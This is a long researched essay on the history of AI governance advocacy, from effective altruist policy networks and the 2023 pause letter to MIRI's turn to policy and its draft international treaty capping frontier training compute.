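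Habryka objected to people who hid what they believed and whom they knew. He didn't fault people for finding the subject hard to explain, since he had the same trouble with contractors and donors. He gave the example of a hearing at which a senator had already brought up apocalyptic risks from AI and asked Matheny how likely they were and how soon they might occur. Matheny said he didn't know, which Habryka took as an attempt to obscure Matheny's views. The answer may also have been true, because experts disagree wildly about both questions, but a witness who wanted to inform the senator could have given a range.

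He had also heard from several effective altruists in Washington that people there recruited one another for important jobs, asked recruits to keep quiet about their connections, and punished those who talked. Jimenez had experienced something milder outside Washington, where a few people in AI governance told her they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked, and wanted her to do the same. She disliked this because it made honesty look like betrayal.

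Jimenez and Habryka disagreed over how far the stigma attached to effective altruism justified keeping ties to it private. Jimenez thought some of the stigma was unfair, because journalists who mentioned a person's ties usually left out the movement's serious thinking and good works. Habryka argued that the collapse of FTX had given the public a good reason to want to know who was connected with whom. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave heavily to effective altruist causes and lobbied Congress while his company was misusing its customers' money. Habryka also feared that officials who discovered the network for themselves would react with the paranoia of the McCarthy era. Jimenez concluded that people needn't raise the subject themselves, but should answer honestly if asked and never ask others to cover for them.

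Both were glad that Politico had written about the network, though Jimenez wished its members had disclosed it first. She also pointed out that people could now see how much exposure hurt the members' work. She thought it had done little harm so far, which would mean that much of the secrecy had been unnecessary.

Habryka's most serious charge was that governance people had delayed public discussion of existential risk. For about five years, he said, they had usually been the loudest voices telling others not to discuss it in public, for fear of looking like clowns. People stopped listening to them after FTX collapsed. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause, TIME published an article by Yudkowsky, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement on extinction. Habryka thought these had moved policy more than the quiet work had, and that people could have spoken out at least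 a year earlier. He saw a decent chance that they could have changed the debate in 2015, when Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind were all taking the subject seriously.

Jimenez was not convinced that anyone could have spoken loudly about extinction before ChatGPT without the backlash people feared. Habryka himself raised this as another possibility.

The record from 2015 and 2016 supports only part of his claim. Speaking out was possible, because famous people did it. Thousands of people, including many AI researchers, signed an open letter in January 2015 on making AI beneficial, and Musk gave $10 million for safety research. But they asked for research, as MIRI and Bostrom did when the White House invited responses in 2016. A public campaign in 2015 might have made fears of superintelligence respectable sooner, which would have been valuable. But there is no sign that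 it would have produced a law, or that its leaders would have known which law to ask for.

### Why the agenda had no halt in it

None of the institutes made stopping frontier training its goal. Dafoe came closest when he wrote that safety might require "extensive surveillance of AI projects with ready ability to shut them down". But he was describing a power that a future authority might need, and his field was about managing the arrival of advanced AI. He, Bostrom and Flynn had also listed "expeditious progress" among the things that policy on superintelligence should achieve. If AI can cure diseases and end poverty, delaying it would also lead to deaths.

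Open Philanthropy's staff were unsure which policies would help. In 2021 Muehlhauser still saw no consensus on whether it was good or bad to speed up AI. In April 2023 he published a list of twelve measures for the United States that he tentatively thought would help, including a licence for developing frontier models and a way to shut down large training runs quickly. The shutdown measure is similar to the "off switch" that MIRI later proposed, except that he described something to keep ready for an emergency and MIRI wanted to use it.

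People in the field also feared starting a race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), an article in an AI policy newsletter, describes a field that worked quietly for years because of this fear. Demanding a halt to AI development would have conflicted with that approach, since it is about the most conspicuous warning anyone can give.

The institutes also needed access to officials, and an adviser who told a Pentagon official in 2019 to help stop AI research would probably have lost it. Habryka thought people in AI governance had also been protecting their standing with the AI companies. The two groups had close ties. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board, and Dafoe moved from GovAI to DeepMind. These ties don't show that anyone dropped a proposal to please a company, and people who thought a halt was unwise would have behaved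 the same way. But a researcher who hoped to work at DeepMind had little reason to investigate whether governments could shut it down.

GovAI still works within these limits. Its eight research areas in 2026 include the regulation of frontier AI and international cooperation. One of its questions is how companies can manage risks "without hindering innovation and adoption", which excludes measures meant to hinder innovation, such as a ban on frontier training.

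### Researchers and advocates

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe tried to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that closed that year for lack of money. Using organisations' websites and LinkedIn, he sorted people by job title, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate, and split the time of managers and support staff between the two groups. He got the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to one.

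He left out his own ten staff, but counting them all as advocates would still have given a ratio of about three to one. He also tried assuming that researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as professionals, which brought the ratio down to a little under three. He did not publish the names because many people in the field prefer not to draw attention to themselves, so others can't easily check his classifications.

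Green-Lowe argued that this was backwards. In his view, research on AI policy helps only if someone turns it into a draft law and someone else persuades a politician to support it. Research is worth funding when many advocates will use it, he thought, but when there are only a few, the researchers would do more good as advocates themselves. He had a strong interest in this conclusion, since most of the large funders in AI safety had refused to support his group. His argument also depends on researchers already knowing what to ask for. That was more plausible in 2025 than in 2018, because by 2025 there were plenty of proposals that nobody had taken to Congress.

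Funders had heard this complaint before, in response to *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act* (tlevin, 2023), a December 2023 LessWrong post explaining Europe's new AI law. A commenter told tlevin, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, that his employer was too wary of campaigns and lobbying. The commenter suspected that its money and culture had pushed the whole field towards research.

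tlevin replied in a personal capacity. Open Philanthropy had paid for some advocacy, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and by the policy writer Sam Hammond. He said both had good records of explaining policy to the people who mattered and understood the technical problems. He was personally keen on more advocacy than he thought his employer should fund, because a grant had to meet a higher standard and Open Philanthropy was not always the right funder for a project. He conceded that it had published too little about its thinking, but said that an increasingly hostile environment limited how open it could be without harming the groups it supported.

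Above all, he wanted people to do the kind of advocacy they were good at. Someone who had spent years in Congress should meet staffers, and someone who wrote well should start a blog. He was "very, very nervous" about winning quickly with bad arguments, and he wanted advocates to avoid accurate but misleading claims and to say how strong their evidence was. They should also try to keep both parties on board and not make enemies of people who worked on bias in AI.

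These standards are sensible but hard on newcomers, because a group with no record can't show that it is good at lobbying until somebody pays it to lobby. The standards also favour modest requests, because a demand that shocks people makes enemies however honestly the advocate presents it. tlevin thought calling for a pause was "complicated" because the public seemed to like the idea, but it might put off the experts whom politicians would consult.

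Green-Lowe's experience with Congress suggests that much of the work needed no new research. In December 2024 he met with at least five offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a member's district office asked him for something explaining what a data centre is.

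## How rationalists turned to policy from 2022 on

MIRI gave up on its main research programme more than two years before it turned to governments. In 2017 its researchers had begun looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand and aim. They wanted to do this without gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that companies use to train chatbots. They kept most of this work private. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or they had carried out the work badly. They also thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon someone might build general AI.

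In December 2020, MIRI said it might take in researchers with a wider range of approaches, commit to a new approach of its own, or reuse parts of the old one. None of these plans involved governments. MIRI could afford any of them, since Open Philanthropy alone had given it $4.38 million that year. But its leaders thought most other people's alignment research was no better than their own, and they spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a plan and arguing with other researchers.

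In April 2022, in the middle of this search, Yudkowsky published a post calling survival "unattainable". Its title gave MIRI's new strategy as "death with dignity", and many readers couldn't tell how much of the post was an April Fool's joke. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the pessimism was real, though the title was a joke. The degree of pessimism varied within MIRI. When the colleague had surveyed its researchers a year earlier, only five replied, and they put the chance of disaster at anywhere from 66 to 98 percent.

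The post also proposed a measure of progress. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply, says Yudkowsky wanted people to maximise the log odds of humanity's survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts the same. Raising the chance of survival from 1 percent to 2 percent therefore counts for about as much as raising it from 50 percent to 67. This gives people a reason to work on long shots, such as a worldwide ban on frontier training. The reply also describes talk of dying as demotivating.

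MIRI did not pursue that long shot in 2022. Later that year, a staff member still called direct work on alignment the most useful thing the world could be doing. MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their own research but were not yet hopeful about governments either.

### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace, who had run the surveys of AI researchers with Dafoe, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* at AI Impacts on 22 December 2022. ChatGPT had come out about three weeks earlier, but she had been arguing the point with people for months.

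Grace began by describing a double standard. In her account, some people had tried to design a godlike, perfectly good machine because the problem was important and they thought they were very clever, and they gave up after about fifteen years. When others suggested trying to stop dangerous AI from being built instead, they replied that it would be delusional to expect to coordinate so many people. Grace wanted them to judge both plans by the same standard of ambition. Her first guess was that slowing AI down was probably a good idea, but she said she was undecided about any particular method.

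She also argued that restraint is common. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures had often adopted similar caution without formal agreements. These examples show that people sometimes hold back a technology despite profit and curiosity, but they are less reassuring about AI because no industry was spending billions of dollars a year on human cloning.

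Grace thought the idea of slowing AI down made people picture terrorism or a world government, so they dropped it quickly. She had more ordinary measures in mind, such as restricting the supply of computing power, persuading funders to support other research, or getting laboratories to agree in advance on when to stop. People can also behave alike without a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it would be bad for them, and she thought good information about a sufficiently dangerous AI might have the same effect.

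Her reply to the fear of losing a race used a series of simple games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which building costs one unit and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Grace then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose everything, which costs them ten units each. A player's average results become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
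|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

The best choice is now to copy the rival, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. If Grace's other numbers stay the same, then whatever the rival does, building is better when the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and holding back is better when it is above 90 percent. The numbers are invented, and Grace pointed out that human extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building an AI. A larger penalty would make holding back attractive at much lower risk. But the games show that two governments could agree that AI is dangerous and still race, if they thought the danger moderate.

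In a more complex model, she gave unsafe AI only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and assumed that the rival put all its effort into speed. She also assumed that each side's safety research was half as useful to the other. Putting everything into safety guaranteed that the rival would win, but it was still the best choice because it brought the rival halfway to a safe machine.

Grace described another reason for the community's silence. Many people who worried about AI had friends at the companies building it and saw a campaign against those companies as a betrayal. Some feared that AI researchers would see them as enemies and stop listening to them about safety. Grace answered that nobody has a right to endanger the world, and that many AI researchers were worried too. The typical researcher in her survey put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. She added that if a campaign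 would ruin these friendships, people outside the AI safety community could run it.

She also worried less than most about ignorant regulators. She argued that speeding up a particular technology requires understanding it, but regulators slow things down by accident every day. That is true, though a clumsy law can also slow the safety research that a delay is meant to allow. Even a year's delay seemed valuable to her, since eight billion people would each have another year and only a few needed to use it well. Public opinion can also change fast, as it did in February 2020 when Covid-19 spread.

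### Six months or indefinitely

ChatGPT reportedly gained 100 million users within two months, a figure MIRI repeated in its newsletter. Many users were talking to a capable AI for the first time, and it became much easier to bring up where the technology was heading. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley. The letter asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose one if the laboratories would not. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts were to write safety rules for independent auditors to enforce.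 People could still use existing systems and do most other AI research.

The Decoder reported that the signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and three DeepMind researchers. Within days the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, and the total number of signers has since passed 31,000. Pranksters had added some false names after the letter leaked early.

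The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It admitted that the new regulators and audits the institute wanted would take longer than that, but the institute hoped the pause would help build the political will for them. No leading company paused, but the letter led newspapers around the world to cover the idea of stopping.

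Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In an essay that TIME published on 29 March, the day the letter came out, he called a six-month pause better than nothing but thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. It discussed AI that could compete with humans, while he was worried about AI that surpassed them, and he thought a laboratory might cross that line without noticing. Getting from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than sixty years, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe could easily take half as long. He also argued that people could not learn from a failed attempt, as they usually do, because it would kill everyone.

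Friends had told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard about the risk of extinction, often said that maybe we should not build it, then. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. He thought such people deserved to know what stopping would take:

- an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies
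- the closure of the large computing clusters on which companies train AI
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, which would fall over the years
- tracking of every GPU sold, the type of chip on which most AI runs

The ceiling has to fall because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation. Suppose it starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, training a system that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take an eighth as much, so the ceiling would have to drop to 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP to keep the same limit on ability.

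The most notorious passage was about enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that they should fear a war between nations less than a violation of the moratorium, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

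Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied two days later that he opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. He meant that allies should bomb the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He said they should announce this well in advance so that nobody misjudged them, as he thought countries had misjudged each other before both world wars. When people accused him of advocating violence, he answered that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that an honest writer admits it. He distinguished lawful force by governments from violence by individuals.

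He conceded that threatening to attack countries that had never signed an agreement would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. It is a weak precedent for the hardest case, a nuclear-armed country, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In an effective altruist discussion of the essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter objected that pre-emptive strikes on nuclear powers were the kind of crazy-sounding calculation that people in the movement say they reject.

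Yudkowsky's proposal follows fairly directly from his belief that a rogue cluster would probably kill everyone. A government that put the danger at 5 percent, or thought the next training run was unlikely to be the fatal one, could reasonably decide that bombing wasn't worth the risk of starting a nuclear war. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. He wrote that he had spent twenty years looking for other options and that he expected everyone to die.

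### MIRI's new strategy

The essay was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and the reaction surprised MIRI. In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That autumn Malo Bourgon, who was becoming MIRI's chief executive, attended a Senate forum, which the majority leader opened by asking the guests to estimate the chance of doom.

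MIRI changed its strategy during 2023 and set out the new one in January 2024. Its first priority was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its second was communicating with the public, mainly to support that goal, and its third was research. Bourgon said MIRI made the change because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the response to its public statements had made it more hopeful about policy. Most of its researchers expected general AI soon, with a median answer of nine years in a poll in autumn 2023. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than anything else.

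MIRI's turn to policy depended on both parts of the calculation described in the earlier debate over Yudkowsky's change of mind. MIRI had lost faith in its main research by 2020, but it made governments its priority only after the public reaction of 2023. Its leaders did not mention any change of mind about the forum's no-politics rule. People can misjudge their own motives, but the dates support the leaders' account.

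One staff member dissented in a footnote to the new strategy. This person thought research was still MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and expected more from persuading the people who ran AI laboratories than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. The strategy also included Yudkowsky and Soares's long-term hope that humanity would use the delay to make people cleverer, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and then let those people solve alignment.

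In May 2024, MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, published her team's plan to persuade the major powers to stop all frontier AI development worldwide before it was too late. MIRI hoped to reach policymakers, their staff, their national security advisers, and their constituents. It also planned to keep arguing with technical experts, because only they could hold it to a high standard.

People had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window and save up credibility. She declined for three reasons. Other organisations already worked that way, and many people in them agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public. Audiences were tired of politicians' manoeuvres and would notice that MIRI was being candid. And she thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that everyone, including their own children, would otherwise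 die, and that without this understanding they would bargain any bill down to something useless.

This was the opposite of what Olivia Jimenez had seen in Washington, where people who worried about extinction talked about terrorists instead. The case for bluntness depends on what one is asking for. Quieter advisers had helped to obtain chip controls and a reporting rule from officials who did not fear superintelligence, so politicians can do something useful without believing in doom. But it is hard to imagine a government closing its most valuable companies' data centres if nobody had told it about the risk of extinction. Duleba accepted that some people would stop inviting MIRI, and that MIRI, as a newcomer to politics, was probably making mistakes.

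MIRI's plan also ruled out organising protests and building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because others did both better. MIRI wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, who was already overstretched. It had trouble hiring because it wanted people who wrote very well, shared its outlook and used only valid arguments.

A second new team, on technical governance, studied how governments could detect and stop dangerous AI training. In its first year it answered requests for advice from American agencies and the United Nations. It then took part in drafting the code of practice for the EU's AI law, and in 2025 it wrote MIRI's draft international agreement.

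### A book as a campaign

The communications team's largest project was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. Duleba had planned a short book for general readers, with an online reference covering the complications it left out. Yudkowsky and Soares said they aimed to rally "enough key decision-makers and regular people to take AI seriously".

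The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). MIRI gave no sales figure, and a rank only compares a book with others in a given week. It did say that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book earned, as it had expected. Interviews with the authors, on programmes such as The Ezra Klein Show, drew millions of views.

MIRI collected endorsements from people whom politicians might trust more than a research institute in Berkeley. They included a retired three-star general, several former directors on the White House National Security Council, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Bengio and the geneticist George Church also gave their support, as did Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Because Goldberg and Bannon disagree about most political issues, having both was especially useful for keeping AI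 from becoming a party issue.

MIRI acknowledged that journalists were divided, with some calling the book essential and others dismissing it. The most substantial objection was Kraus's, that the authors claim near-certainty about questions nobody has settled. This also matters for the campaign, because a reader who finishes the book thinking that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone has good reason to want strict controls but may feel misled by the title. But Grace's games show why the authors might care about certainty, since a government that thinks the risk is moderate may decide to race.

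MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect. It reported that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive over the year, and that some members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. A bestseller is a good way to start such conversations, but MIRI had an interest in seeing the book as a success and was asking for donations at the time.

### What MIRI spends

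MIRI changed its work much more than its budget:

| Year | Spending | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Alignment research |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Looking for a new plan |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Hiring for communications and governance |
| 2025 | $7.1 million (estimated) | The book and the draft agreement |
| 2026 | $8 million (budgeted) | Expanding both new teams |

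At the end of 2022 MIRI employed eleven people and had about $20 million in assets, according to the forum user Roko, who asked what the staff were doing. Its communications team grew from two people at the start of 2024, by MIRI's later account, to about seven at the end of 2025, including Yudkowsky and Soares. For 2026 MIRI budgeted $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The research was now mostly on governance, though MIRI still supported a little alignment research. The rest of the budget was for running the organisation.

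Some donors wanted more evidence of results. When MIRI published its review of 2024, one reader complained that it gave barely any details of what the institute had done. A member of the communications team agreed that it was short on details and said that much of the year had gone into hiring and projects that were still secret. A year later, in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other groups with similar aims. The question is fair, but a campaign to change what governments think possible may show few results for years and then succeed quickly, or it may never succeed.

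Donors funded MIRI anyway. MIRI asked for $6 million in December 2025, in its first fundraiser for six years, and raised $3.4 million, nearly half of it from a matching grant by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that MIRI had roughly tripled its reserves. By September 2026 MIRI had also started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and was publishing memos, including one on China's statements in favour of cooperation.

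### The Center for AI Policy

MIRI is a charity, so American law limits how much it may lobby. The Center for AI Policy, which opened in Washington in 2023, was a different kind of non-profit and could lobby freely. Its first executive director, Thomas Larsen, had been a technical AI safety researcher. His successor, Jason Green-Lowe, had spent more than a decade in product safety litigation and compliance work, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe*.

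In a 2023 post seeking staff, the Center for AI Policy proposed a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware and license frontier development. It also wanted strict liability for severe harms, so a victim would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. In April 2024, the group turned these ideas into a full draft law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, so it had a bill to give a senator, which rationalists had lacked in 2018. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) also proposed a dedicated government office and emergency powers, and the group invited congressional offices to use whichever parts they liked.

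This was a much smaller demand than MIRI's, because it let a company that satisfied the regulator train a more powerful model, which MIRI's plan allowed nobody to do. The following April, the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a revised bill that relied on independent experts to verify that systems were safe. Congress passed neither bill. The group also promoted narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists a bill on labelling AI among those in the group's disclosures.

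In two years the group's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers, or about four a week. Green-Lowe estimated that the average staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a single meeting could use up all of that time. The group also ran eight briefings and a day on which researchers showed politicians what dangerous AI systems could do. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills. One change gave a safety office more powers. A former employee who later reviewed this record concluded that nobody really knew how much difference the group had made, because it had mostly been building relationships for later.

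The group ran out of money in 2025, which Green-Lowe blamed on funders' preference for research. The former employee agreed with much of this and estimated that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding went to advocacy. Large funders employed about four academic researchers for every advocacy expert, and probably favoured the sort of work they knew. They also feared that a clumsy lobbyist would make AI a partisan issue, or use up politicians' patience before someone better arrived.

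But people who knew the funders told the former employee that the group's own failings were the main cause, and the employee came to give those failings more weight. The group had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two of the founding team left early. A funder who saw these problems could have turned the group down and still been willing to pay for lobbying. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did support the group, which also counts against the idea that funders as a whole had ruled out advocacy.

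Moskovitz's gift to MIRI, made less than a year after the closure, shows that large sums were available for a more radical message. But MIRI had a bestseller and a twenty-five-year history, and its status as a charity made it easier to fund regardless of merit. American donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to lobbying groups, and many foundations can't give to lobbying groups at all. Small donors who don't need the deduction could provide part of the missing money, but they have trouble judging a lobbyist whose most useful conversations are private.

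The former employee thought nobody had replaced the group in promoting a strong federal safety law, and offered the group's internal documents to anyone who wanted to try.

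## How an international ban on frontier training would work

Unlike the Center for AI Policy's bills, the treaty that MIRI's technical governance team drafted in November 2025 would halt frontier training worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and describes its numbers as guesses that would need further study.

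The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test a machine for that ability, so most of the articles regulate things inspectors can count or watch, such as chips. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they intended.

### Who would join

The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

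Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because neither can stop AI development alone. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, so they want nearly every country to join.

Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while the coalition would normally refuse to sell chips to anyone else. The coalition could restrict supply because production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. MIRI cites these bottlenecks in answer to the worry that AI development would move abroad. It also suggests that members ban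 imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, so that companies there couldn't undercut members' companies.

Taiwan would be hard to include because China claims it and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan, with its present status, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

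### Which training would need permission

The draft sorts training by the amount of computation it takes:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A new model, up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| A new model, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| A new model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More training for a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

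Training a model with 20 billion adjustable numbers on eight trillion words takes about 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the cap. The cap is a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's order required companies to report. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of this size would cost around a million dollars. It would also use about a quarter of the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

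People could keep using existing models of any size. The technical body could also allow exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine. Anyone who wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show inspectors the code and data and use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could halt the run if the model began to behave worryingly.

MIRI would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation is used to train it, but nobody knows what a model can do until it is trained. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need either. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. The comparison supports a low cap but doesn't show how low, since the same reasoning would also support 10²³ or 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI accepts that a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be a gamble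 because it might not be low enough.

### The largest unregistered cluster

A cap on training would not work if people could train in secret, so the draft also limits how much computing power anyone may keep unsupervised. Members would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, chips widely used to train AI, and put it in a monitored building. Owners of the smaller of these clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals own more.

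The limit is meant to make a banned run impractically slow on unregistered chips. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and half the maximum speed, which they call realistic but optimistic:

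- 16 chips × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about 731 days

The owner would need two years to reach the cap, or four with 16-bit numbers. Reaching 10²² FLOP, the point at which training needs approval, would take only a week. The chip limit therefore does little to stop people from training medium-sized models without permission.

Someone might also link many small clusters over the internet. The original draft forbade this but made it hard to detect, so MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a limit on how much memory an unregistered cluster can have.

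### Better algorithms

The two-year figure assumes that nobody finds a more efficient way to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found that it fell to between a sixteenth and a sixtieth. If such progress continued under the agreement, 16 H100s could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today in:

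| Yearly gain in efficiency | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 731 days | 244 days | 81 days |
| 16 times | 731 days | 46 days | 3 days |
| 60 times | 731 days | 12 days | 5 hours |

The higher figures may be overestimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, lists three estimates, all of about a three- or fourfold improvement a year. MIRI's figures also measure how quickly developers learn to match existing models with less compute, which may be easier than reaching an ability no model has had. But even at the lowest rate, three years of progress would cut the two years to 27 days.

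The draft's main answer is to restrict research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, and more efficient chips. Members would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the research the coalition prohibited. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. A new training method would not be on the approved list, so nobody could openly use it in a run above 10²² FLOP. If efficiency improved anyway, tests on medium-sized models should reveal it, and the technical body could lower the limits.

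Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor the most important AI researchers. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The coalition would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in companies that used to do AI research. One guess, in a MIRI post on cheating, is that progress on algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 people stopped.

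The research restrictions are the weakest part of the draft. MIRI does not yet have a workable definition of the research it wants to restrict. Limits on chips help only partly, because early research suggests that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A researcher could make such a discovery on a legal cluster, though it would be hard to test on a large model without inspectors noticing.

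The draft also depends on AI systems not doing the research themselves. Scher and colleagues focused on training because running the models of August 2025 did not seem to speed up AI research much. They warned that once it did, governments would also have to supervise how people used models, which would be more intrusive. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, and the draft would let people keep running them. A government that adopted it today would need much stricter rules on the use of existing models than Scher and colleagues expected.

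### Finding the chips

The coalition would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could reach the cap soonest:

| Cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the cap | Coalition aims to register it by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The coalition would find clusters of most sizes at about the time those clusters could finish a banned run started on the first day. The draft requires members to register everything within 120 days, but it estimates that the search for the smallest clusters will take much longer.

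Tracking chips could begin with sales records, since manufacturers and distributors know who bought most of them. Inspectors at the factories could follow new chips to a registered data centre. This would work much better for future chips than for those already smuggled. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A software update could also make chips report their location, but an owner with something to hide could refuse it.

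Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines, the substations and the heat. A government might disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant, which also use a lot of power, so inspectors would have to visit to check. Intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. Satellites are less reliable for sites with 1,000 and no use for sites with 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric cars.

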